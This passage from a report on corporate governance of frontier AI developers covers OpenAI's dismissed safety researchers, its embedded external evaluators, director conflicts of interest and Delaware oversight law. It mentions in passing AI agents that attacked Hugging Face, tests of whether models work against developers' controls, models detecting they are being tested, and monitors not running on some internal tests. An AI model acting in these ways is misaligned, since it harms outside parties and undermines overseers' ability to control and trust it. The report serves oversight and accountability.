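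A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why such a channel can be hard to maintain. Three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal body, the Mission Advisory Council. They warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Of the three, Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Mikita Balesni had worked on alignment tests.

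thezvi described OpenAI's stated ground as some form of inappropriate information-sharing in an outside collaboration on safety. The three gave a different account of each case:

- Korbak tried to follow the rules for dealing with outside investigators, which OpenAI was still developing during the investigation.
- Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.
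- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She opened a sensitive message by accident, after the IT department had failed to remove her access, and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking the story about a less monitorable model design to The Information.

Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it cannot publish, and any company must be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets. The three signed specific claims that former colleagues could contradict. The directors can check some of these claims more easily than the public can. For example, they could ask each other whether they knew about Balesni's work.

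Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may conclude that discussing safety with outsiders or directors is dangerous. People with a grievance claim that employees are already afraid, but the claim is plausible after three sudden departures. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help whichever side is right, because staff would know what they could safely say and OpenAI could enforce its limits fairly. The SSC could insist on such rules without any technical expertise.

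### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its models, data and staff. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, announced agreements with four organisations. The payment information in this table comes from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

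| Assessor | What it will examine | Paid by OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI | Whether models work against their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Yes |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Yes |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training that rewards successful attempts | No |
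| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No |

METR and Transluce may still accept free computing from OpenAI. METR is also due to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems, but as of November METR and OpenAI had not agreed on the scope of that work.

The pilots allow for much more work than the Hugging Face investigation did. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers had six days on site for that investigation and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Their time on site comes to at most 18 working days in total. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, which comes to about 500 working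 days if all six are full-time.

The evaluators will also see material that outsiders rarely do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). What each evaluator gets depends on the assessment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of one agreement. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier tests. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

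Transluce wrote that this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's evaluators may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

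These limits could keep directors from getting the information they need. An engineer worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to approach an evaluator who has to tell the company first. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. It has legitimate secrets to protect, and a first attempt may reasonably start small. But the published terms fall well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

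OpenAI can also limit what the public learns. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

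The SSC will see more than the public does. Transluce will give it the complete, unredacted findings, and Infobae reports that OpenAI says the committee will have access to full reports and can speak with the assessors directly. Transluce must first take any dispute to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate to executives and the SSC, and if that fails, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The directors will therefore have technical evidence that management cannot edit before they see it.

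Management can still affect what the evaluators find. If OpenAI withholds a log, even the unredacted report will lack it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That plan is therefore especially useful to lay directors, who may not understand an analysis of a model's reasoning but can ask an executive why an evaluator could not see the records it requested.

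The assessments are also limited in scope. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says one function of third-party assessments is to check how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions are well supported. Transluce's pilot does some of this, and a longer assessment planned for early 2027 would cover how test results inform release decisions. But thezvi observed that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to study internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed. An SSC that relied only on these reports could learn a lot about the models without finding out that staff had skipped a review.

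The four assessors also differ in how independent they are. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like a contractor to management than an adviser to the board. thezvi cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to test its methods for preventing deception, so it knows the subject well but may have to reassess work it contributed to.

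Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access would give evaluators much more to examine than METR had when it reviewed the company's August *Risk Report*, relying solely on the report itself. But that access does not settle who chooses the evaluators or whether they can take a concern straight to the board's safety and risk committee. Without a route to the directors, an evaluator who could read every Slack message might discover a serious problem and be able to report it only to the people responsible for it.

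### If directors cannot judge claims, can they judge advisers?

One objection to all five arrangements is that a board that cannot judge management's claims cannot judge an adviser's either. It might hire an incompetent adviser, or ignore a competent one who disagrees with a persuasive CEO.

Choosing an adviser is easier, because directors can do it when no release date is approaching and take their time over the appraisals and track records that Goldman recommends. But even with a good adviser, directors must decide what to do when the adviser and management disagree.

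Directors could hire competing advisers and agree in advance on how to treat a disagreement. Suppose three advisers examine each model independently, and each objects to 60 percent of the models with a serious flaw and, by mistake, to 10 percent of the safe ones. If one objection is enough to delay a release, the board delays about 94 percent of the flawed models (1 − 0.4³) and 27 percent of the safe ones (1 − 0.9³). If it takes two objections, the figures fall to about 65 percent and 3 percent. Directors can choose between these rules without knowing which adviser is right, but they have to decide how many unnecessary delays they would accept to stop a dangerous release, which is a proper question for a board.

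The percentages are invented, and real advisers would not be fully independent if they all used data the developer had selected. OpenAI's four assessors also do little to check one another's work, because they mostly examine different things. Transluce comes closest to giving a second opinion, but on OpenAI's own tests rather than the other assessors' work.

Published reasons also help because outside researchers can point out mistakes that the directors would miss. This works poorly for unreleased models, including those that attacked Hugging Face. Transluce may not publish its results on internal-only models, so the SSC may be the only reader of those results outside management with the authority to act.

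Expert directors are therefore most useful for reading such reports. Kolter and Christiano could tell the rest of the SSC whether an evaluator had tried hard enough to provoke bad behaviour, or whether a redacted detail mattered. If Narasimhan and Liddell received an equally detailed report at Anthropic, they would need Dario Amodei or a hired adviser to explain it. Advisers can do far more of the technical work than part-time directors can, but a board with advisers still benefits from having one member who can follow that work.

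Even a clear and correct report may have no effect if the directors don't have to respond. The SSC could promise each assessor a written reply stating which findings it accepts, why it rejects the rest and what it will require OpenAI to do. A lawyer could run this procedure, and an assessor who received no reply could say so publicly. OpenAI's lawyers might well advise against the promise, because a written rejection of a safety warning would be damaging evidence in a case like California's. The directors might also commission fewer assessments to avoid answering them, so the promise would work best with a fixed schedule of assessments.

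## Can a director be expert in AI and independent of the AI industry?

A safety committee that relies on outside assessors still needs a member who can understand their reports, and that member should be independent of the company and its rivals. Few people meet both conditions, because most current knowledge of frontier models comes from working at a handful of companies.

Universities used to build many of the leading models. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Nearly 70 percent of people finishing AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 percent in 2004. The facts a safety committee most needs, such as how a company trains its agents or which activity its monitors miss, are usually trade secrets. Outsiders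 can learn them only by taking a job at the company or by testing its models on terms the company sets.

AI experts often own shares in AI companies. Christopher Olah, who leads Anthropic's research into the inner workings of its models, was due to hold about 239.5 million shares after the company's share sale, according to Financial Express. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* assumes a price of $74 a share, which would make his stake worth $17.7 billion. A delay that lowered the share price by 1 percent would cost him about $177 million on paper. He and the other founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which weakens their personal financial motive, but the pledges are not binding.

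Other experts sell services to developers or have left one over a disagreement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Someone like Coxon has recent knowledge and clearly doesn't defer to his former employer. But he might find it hard to accept good evidence from that employer, and few executives would want him on their board.

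The field is also small enough for personal ties to matter. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky, who joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's new safety director thus belonged to the same circle of friends and family as the two people who later became Anthropic's top executives. These ties show how hard it would be to find an expert with none at all, though they don't make any of these people dishonest.

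### The ties of particular directors

The table shows the ties that several OpenAI directors have or had, why the company might still want these directors on its board, and what it has publicly done about the ties.

| Director | Tie | Benefit | Public remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company | Knows how attackers defeat safeguards | Sits only on the Foundation's board |
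| Paul Christiano | Once led alignment research at OpenAI; advises the US government's AI testing centre | Knows how models fail and how to test them | Sits only on the Foundation's board; recuses himself from some government work |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service uses OpenAI's models and competes with ChatGPT | Sees rival models as a buyer | None specific to him |
| Helen Toner (until 2023) | Studied AI developers as her job | Could compare OpenAI with its rivals | None agreed in advance |
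| David Vélez and Robin Vince | Run companies that buy from OpenAI | Know finance and regulated business | None specific to them |

Kolter describes himself on his website as Gray Swan's co-founder and chief technical adviser, and as a "Chief Expert" at the engineering company Bosch. Gray Swan has worked with OpenAI, the developer he oversees. OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, a model released in January 2025, describes a contest that Gray Swan ran to find ways around the model's safeguards. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has also used a Gray Swan test. How much either developer pays Gray Swan does not appear to be public.

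This work could bias Kolter in more than one direction. If OpenAI is a customer, he has a reason not to annoy its management. But Gray Swan also profits when developers worry about security, so he has a reason to demand more testing. His expertise comes from the same source as the conflict, since he worked with the team behind Gray Swan on his attacks on chatbots' safeguards. "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing," he said in The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024). He is right, but he also has a financial interest in that view because Gray Swan sells outside auditing.

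Keeping Kolter off the PBC's board separates him from a board that owes duties to shareholders, but it does little about his possible conflict of interest, which comes from his own company, Gray Swan. Leaving the room whenever the SSC discusses Gray Swan's work, or selling his stake, would address that conflict more directly. Dan Hendrycks, another co-founder, chose to divest, according to a comment on the forum thread *Zico Kolter Joins OpenAI’s Board of Directors*. OpenAI has not disclosed whether Kolter has taken either step.

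Christiano's main safeguard against a conflict of interest is recusal, which protects the government more than OpenAI. He remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". This prevents him from helping OpenAI through a lenient test or hurting a competitor through a harsh one. The government also loses one of its most experienced evaluators for the work he knows best.

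The recusal's wording seems to let him keep advising on standards that would apply to every developer, including OpenAI. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA* predicted that the recusal would not calm wider worries about the industry's influence on policy, and this gap is one reason to agree. He could remove this conflict by leaving the government, but he would then lose his most recent source of knowledge about other companies' models.

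The recusal doesn't cover two of Christiano's ties. He spent four years at OpenAI, and neither his statement on joining nor the Foundation's announcement mentions whether he still has a financial interest in the company. METR, whose findings the SSC will read, began as a team inside his Alignment Research Center. He knows METR's methods well enough to spot a weak report, but he may be inclined to judge its work favorably. Disclosing any financial interest in OpenAI and asking Kolter to lead the discussion of METR's work would resolve most of these concerns.

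D'Angelo is both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI. On November 6, 2023, OpenAI announced a service that let users build their own versions of ChatGPT, much as Poe let them build bots. The board dismissed Altman eleven days later, and some commentators suspected a commercial motive. No evidence for this has emerged, and D'Angelo kept his seat when Altman returned, which would be surprising if Altman's side had believed it. D'Angelo still has a conflict of interest because he sits on the SSC, which may learn about unreleased models before other companies do, and that information would be valuable to Poe. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general to maintain a conflict-of-interest policy, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not disclosed the policy's details.

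### Toner's paper

Toner's case differs from these because her tie was independent research. In October 2023, while she was a director, she published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. *Decoding Intentions* discusses how companies and governments can make promises believable by giving something up. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude, which it contrasts with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and the "frantic corner-cutting" that followed at other companies.

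The next month, *The New York Times* reported that Altman had complained to Toner that the paper was harmful to OpenAI, which the Federal Trade Commission was then investigating. She defended it as an academic paper. According to the newspaper, senior figures at OpenAI then discussed whether to remove her. She later accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her out. Altman denies being dishonest.

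Altman's objection was reasonable, since directors owe their organisation loyalty and a regulator may give unusual weight to a director's public criticism. But OpenAI was a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, so loyalty to it didn't necessarily mean protecting its reputation. If Toner had left OpenAI out of the comparison, readers could fairly have accused her of shielding her own organisation.

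A rule agreed in advance would have helped, such as one letting Toner publish her views as long as she used no confidential information and warned the chair first. Kolter may need the same rule, since his academic work includes finding attacks on chatbots, and a successful one could embarrass OpenAI. The company now seems more tolerant of public disagreement than it was in 2023. On the day it announced Christiano's appointment, he explicitly included OpenAI in his criticism of the industry.

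### Laypeople have ties too

Choosing directors who aren't AI specialists does not guarantee independence from the AI industry. Neither Vélez nor Vince is an AI specialist, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) described their appointment as adding Wall Street pedigree. However, Not For Private Gain pointed out that both run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

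A bank might want early access to new models or better prices. It might also want strong safeguards, since banks are obvious targets for AI-assisted cyberattacks. So a director's tie to a bank doesn't always push him towards approving a release, but it does make it harder to tell why he voted for or against one.

Formal tests of independence can miss ties like these. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director who runs another company does not count as independent if that company pays the listed one more than $1 million or 2 percent of its own revenue in a year, whichever is greater. BNY, the bank Vince runs, had revenue of about $18.6 billion in 2024. If OpenAI listed on that exchange, BNY could pay it about $370 million a year and Vince could still pass this test. The board would also have to decide whether he had any other material relationship with OpenAI.

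OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general already leave the PBC's board to make a similar decision about its own members. Not For Private Gain accepted that a strict definition of independence would exclude only Altman, the sole executive on the board, but argued that most of the other directors had business interests that could affect their judgement. It asked OpenAI to publish which directors it counts as independent and why. Directors and their customers could answer that question without any knowledge of AI.

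The shareholdings of Anthropic's outside directors illustrate the same point. Reed Hastings held 9,410 shares before the share sale, worth about $700,000 at the assumed price. But a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more, according to Financial Express. Hastings could not spend that money on himself, because donors cannot take back gifts to such funds. If the fund bought the shares, though, the money it held for causes he supports would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

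### Why executives may tell a tough board less

Even an expert with no ties to the AI industry could have trouble getting information from the CEO. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira (2007) explain why in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, an economic model of a board that both advises the CEO and monitors him. The CEO knows more about the company than the directors do. If he shares what he knows, they can give him better advice, but they can also see when to overrule him. A more independent board is more likely to overrule him, so he may withhold the information.

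A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose good advice is worth 10 points to a CEO, and he loses 40 if the board overrules him. If a friendly board, once informed, would overrule him one time in ten, he loses 4 points on average by sharing information (0.1 × 40), so he shares it. If a tougher board would overrule him three times in ten, he would lose 12, more than the advice is worth, so he stays quiet. The tougher board then knows less and may monitor him worse than the friendly one would have.

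Now suppose the tough board adds an expert, who can give better advice but can also recognise more bad decisions. At a small firm with no researchers of its own, the expert might double the value of the advice to 20 points while raising the chance that the board overrules the CEO to four in ten. The CEO then loses 16 points by sharing information but gains 20 from the advice, so sharing is worthwhile. A frontier AI developer already employs hundreds of specialists, so the advice might be worth only 11 points. The loss from sharing is still 16, so the CEO says less. The theory therefore suggests that an independent expert will find it hardest to get voluntary disclosure at the companies where monitoring matters most.

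Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management. This doesn't carry over to AI safety, because their model measures only shareholders' returns, not the harm an AI system might do to people outside the company. They also assume that the CEO controls what directors learn. An AI developer should instead make disclosure compulsory, for example by requiring a report on every serious incident and letting directors question staff without an executive present.

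An expert may also be better at noticing that a report is missing, which makes silence riskier for the CEO. The numbers above don't include this effect, which could reverse the result if it is strong enough.

Adams and Ferreira also argue that greater independence is less likely to backfire where one board monitors and another advises, since the CEO can speak freely to the advisers. OpenAI's structure is a little like this, with the SSC monitoring from the Foundation and the PBC's board closer to the business. But the two boards share so many members that an executive who confides in one is effectively talking to most of the other.

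Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has rules meant to preserve "a degree of independence" for its trustees along with "a close working relationship" with the company, according to an article by its designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which removes the most direct reason to favour shareholders, but a trustee could still hope for a job there like the one Cuéllar took. A waiting period of two or three years before trustees could take such a job would reduce that temptation, though it might put off good candidates.

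### Independence of outlook

Experts also differ greatly on how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. In 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, while LeCun dismissed fears of an existential threat as "complete B.S." A company could truthfully describe either man as one of the world's leading experts, and it would have a good idea before appointing him of how he was likely to vote.

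Many other AI researchers also disagree about how dangerous AI is. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. Many others thought the chance was much smaller.

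Discussion may not bring the two sides together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people with opposing views to work together on the question. The worried participants, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent records in general forecasting, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group's views changed much. The study selected people who disagreed, so its results are weak evidence about experts in general, but they suggest that a few board meetings won't resolve such disagreements between directors.

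Critics say that safety researchers have prejudged how dangerous AI is. People often enter the field because they already believe the danger is serious, and their funding and reputation depend on others believing it too. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) calls Christiano a "doomer", which implies that he had made up his mind. In 2024, when he joined the government institute that became CAISI, SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that people had called him a former "AI doomer". VentureBeat had reported, citing unnamed sources, that some staff at the institute's parent agency threatened to resign because they feared his outlook would compromise its objectivity.

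People who build models are at least as open to the charge of bias as safety researchers are. They usually join a developer because they think its work will do more good than harm, and they may have spent years answering critics. Admitting that a model is too dangerous could mean admitting that their own work helped create the danger. Many also own shares in a developer, unlike most safety researchers in universities and nonprofits.

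These groups overlap, so a person's job doesn't reliably indicate their outlook. Altman and Dario Amodei both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kolter apparently did not. A commenter on *Zico Kolter Joins OpenAI's Board of Directors* looked for his views on extreme risks when he was appointed and found none. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*, that very few people, even in machine learning, had anticipated the emerging "explosion of risks", and that his committee was "not just talking about existential concerns". The SSC's two experts therefore seem to emphasise different dangers, so they are less likely to both overlook the same one.

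Directors without technical expertise also bring their own views of AI to a board. When Larry Summers joined OpenAI's board, Fortune (2023) observed that he might lack Altman's technical expertise but shared his optimism. Earlier that year, Summers had said there was "no doubt" that AI would eventually bring very large benefits. A board of economists who shared that optimism would not be neutral, even if none of them had ever trained a model.

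Directors can limit the effect of an expert's outlook by asking how strong the evidence is before asking for a verdict. Suppose a worried expert thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has dangerous aims, and a sceptical one puts it at 0.1 percent. The model then passes a test that all safe models and half of dangerous ones would pass. The worried expert should now put the chance at about 11 percent, and the sceptic at about 0.05 percent. They will probably vote differently, but they might still agree that half of dangerous models would pass the test, and a lay director could learn from that answer that the test is weak.

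A person with strong views can still be independent. Christiano has publicly given reasons for his outlook and has invited people to judge developers by results that outsiders can verify. An open-minded director would be able to name evidence that would change their mind in either direction. A board could test for this by asking every candidate, including the optimists, what that evidence would be.

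### Where to look for candidates

A tenured professor can contradict a company without losing their salary, which is probably the best protection any working expert has. But university researchers rarely have access to unreleased models or the computing power needed to train one, and those who stay up to date often rely on industry funding or part-time industry jobs. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) found that, among computer science faculty at four leading universities whose funding could be traced, more than half had received money from large technology companies. OpenAI noted when it appointed Kolter that he had also been chief data scientist at C3.ai, a business software company. He might be less useful to the SSC if he had worked only at his university.

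Former employees know how a developer works from the inside, including which official procedures staff ignore. Selling their shares removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they can't always sell when they want. If the company is private, they usually have to wait for it to arrange a sale, and until then they have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Shares in a listed company such as Anthropic are much easier to sell.

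Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date while they wait to count as independent. American stock exchanges generally don't count a former employee as an independent director until three years after the job ends. A researcher who left a developer when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have qualified in November 2025, after missing the development of nearly all the agents and reasoning models that a safety committee now has to assess. Christiano kept his knowledge current by evaluating frontier models for the government after he left OpenAI.

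Government evaluators may best combine expertise with independence. They can see models from several developers before release, and their income doesn't depend on a developer's shares or contracts. But a director cannot use one company's secrets to oversee another, so evaluators could not use some of what they know. Those who hope to join a board may also be lenient with a developer while testing its models. A public agency also has few such people to spare. Appointing them only after they have left the agency and a waiting period has passed avoids Christiano's double role, though their knowledge would again start to become outdated.

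Scientists from other fields probably have the fewest ties to the AI industry, but they also have the least specialised knowledge of AI. Stubbs, the Harvard physicist on Anthropic's trust, was the first project scientist on what became the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile and served as Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. He is used to looking for errors, though he may not know the ones peculiar to AI, such as models detecting that they are being tested. If an adviser told him about such problems, he might be more useful than a machine-learning professor with a stake in the outcome.

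A scientist like Stubbs would suit a company that already pays independent staff to work for its board. A company without such staff needs a director who can interpret the evidence without help, and a former government evaluator who owns no shares in the industry seems the best choice. Either director would need time for more than four meetings a year.

### One expert or a board of experts?

Adding one expert to a board of generalists is the easiest change, but it gives that person a lot of influence. The others may defer to the expert on every technical matter, effectively making the expert's outlook the board's. If the expert then has to recuse themselves because of a conflict of interest, nobody left on the board can follow the discussion. This could have happened at OpenAI before Christiano joined Kolter on the board.

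A board made up entirely of AI experts might share a mistaken assumption that a drug regulator or a general would have questioned. The field is so small that many of the directors would have worked together, studied under the same people or invested in the same companies. They would also have to approve accounts, contracts and executive pay, and might have as little experience of running a board as OpenAI's directors had in 2023.

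Having two experts on the safety committee, alongside generalists, would avoid most of these difficulties. The experts should come from different backgrounds and disagree about something important, so that the generalists hear a debate rather than one expert's conclusion. OpenAI now has this arrangement. If Kolter has to recuse himself because of Gray Swan, Christiano can stay. If the SSC is discussing the work of METR, which grew out of Christiano's own group, Kolter can question it without that conflict.

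## Does any law or code require directors to have technical expertise?

No law or code written for frontier AI appears to require any director to understand machine learning. Companies can decide for themselves whether to put AI researchers on their safety committees, and OpenAI appointed Kolter and Christiano while Anthropic appointed none. Most of the rules require directors to receive reports and respond to problems. Lawmakers have gone further in a few other fields, mainly accounting and banking.

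### The duty to watch central risks

Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' basic duties. Delaware's corporate statute requires a director to be a human being and leaves any other qualification to the company's charter or bylaws. OpenAI could therefore require its safety committee to include a machine-learning researcher, but the statute does not oblige it to.

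Delaware's courts have added a duty of oversight. In 1996 the Court of Chancery approved a settlement over Caremark International, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting important information to them. Shareholders rarely win such claims. The law firm Goodwin (2019) explained that they must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored red flags.

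*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for risks at the centre of a business. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015. According to Mondaq, three customers died, and the shareholder who sued alleged that inspections had found increasingly severe problems beforehand and that there was no record of the board ever discussing them. According to JD Supra, Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on "operational issues" and chose whether to include food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court held that leaving this to managers' discretion was not enough for a risk that was "essential and mission critical". The company's nominal compliance with food regulations was not enough either, because, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) noted,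 it did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

The court left the design of the system to the directors. They have "great discretion", as quoted in the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, but they must make a good-faith effort. So a board of lawyers and bankers can meet the standard by creating a safety committee, scheduling regular reports and reading them.

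No Delaware court appears to have applied *Marchand* to a frontier AI developer. OpenAI has a committee that reviews major releases, so a court would be unlikely to find that it had no oversight system at all. Incidents during testing are a harder case, because if managers could decide whether the directors heard about the agents' message board, that part of the system would resemble Blue Bell's.

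It is also unclear how far the duty extends beyond obeying the law. Haas, Sotto and colleagues argued in *Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk* (2020) that *Marchand* had implications for technical risks such as cyberattacks. But in 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, even though the full board had allegedly heard nothing about cybersecurity for about two years. The court did so partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. New AI safety laws may therefore affect directors indirectly, since a board that ignores whether its company complies with them is easier to sue.

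### Approving a release on a safety team's report

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate statute allows directors to rely on other people's knowledge. They are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on an outsider if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the person's expertise.

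Suppose a retired lawyer sits on an AI developer's safety committee. The safety team reports that a new model is below the danger threshold, she votes to release it, and criminals then use it to shut down hospitals. She is probably protected from personal liability if she read the report, asked about the parts she did not follow and had no reason to distrust the team, even if a machine-learning researcher would have found the flaw in the report.

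The defence has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the company's sale after a 20-minute talk by the CEO, without seeing any documents. Delaware's Supreme Court held that section 141(e) did not cover them, because it protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court said shareholders could defeat the defence by showing, for example, that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, or that they overlooked an issue so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

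The lawyer would therefore risk being found at fault if she approved the release after reading only a one-line summary, or if she knew that an outside evaluator had disowned the test score she relied on. Even then, her fault might be carelessness rather than bad faith. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many do, so she might owe nothing.

Section 141(e) sets conditions about competence and careful selection when directors rely on outsiders, but not when they rely on the company's own officers and employees. A director who relies on the safety team therefore has less to prove than one who relies on an independent evaluator, even though the team has a greater stake in the answer. A known conflict of interest could still make reliance unreasonable, but the law gives directors little incentive to seek a second opinion.

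Delaware law also gives directors little incentive to learn. Directors can be faulted for consciously ignoring a red flag, but a layperson may honestly fail to recognise one. If the SSC had heard in spring 2026 that monitors were not running on some internal tests, Kolter would have had more difficulty than a lawyer in claiming that he did not see why it mattered. Delaware's courts have treated expert directors inconsistently. In a 2004 case about the buyout of Emerging Communications, the Court of Chancery held a director liable partly because his financial expertise let him see that the price was unfair. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses, the same court declined to hold expert directors to a higher standard of oversight.

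Delaware law also protects the company more directly than the public. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California are the main officials who could enforce its directors' duties.

### Accounting experts and cybersecurity experts

American securities law offers two precedents for making companies say what their directors know. One became law and the other did not.

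Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires public companies to disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert and, if it does not, to explain why. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, defines an expert as someone who understands accounting principles, financial statements, internal controls and the work of an audit committee, and who has relevant experience. The SEC first proposed a narrow definition focused on people who had prepared or audited accounts. After companies complained that too few candidates would qualify, it also accepted people who had supervised such work. The final definition therefore includes many chief executives, whose appointments did not raise share prices in the audit-committee research described earlier.

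A company can satisfy section 407 by disclosing that it has no expert. Stock exchange rules are stricter and require at least one member of the audit committee to have financial expertise or a comparable background. As a listed company, Anthropic must therefore have a director who understands accounts, but it is not required to have an outside director who understands its models.

In March 2022, the SEC proposed a similar disclosure requirement for cybersecurity. Companies would have had to name any director with cybersecurity expertise and describe it, for example by listing a degree, a certificate or earlier work in the field. The SEC dropped this requirement when it adopted its cybersecurity rules in July 2023. It concluded that managers design and run most cybersecurity work, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy can often oversee it without specialist knowledge, as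 they do in other technical fields. Companies that considered such expertise essential could still mention it. Some commenters had also warned that companies would feel pressed to recruit from a small pool of specialists, leaving less room on the board for other skills.

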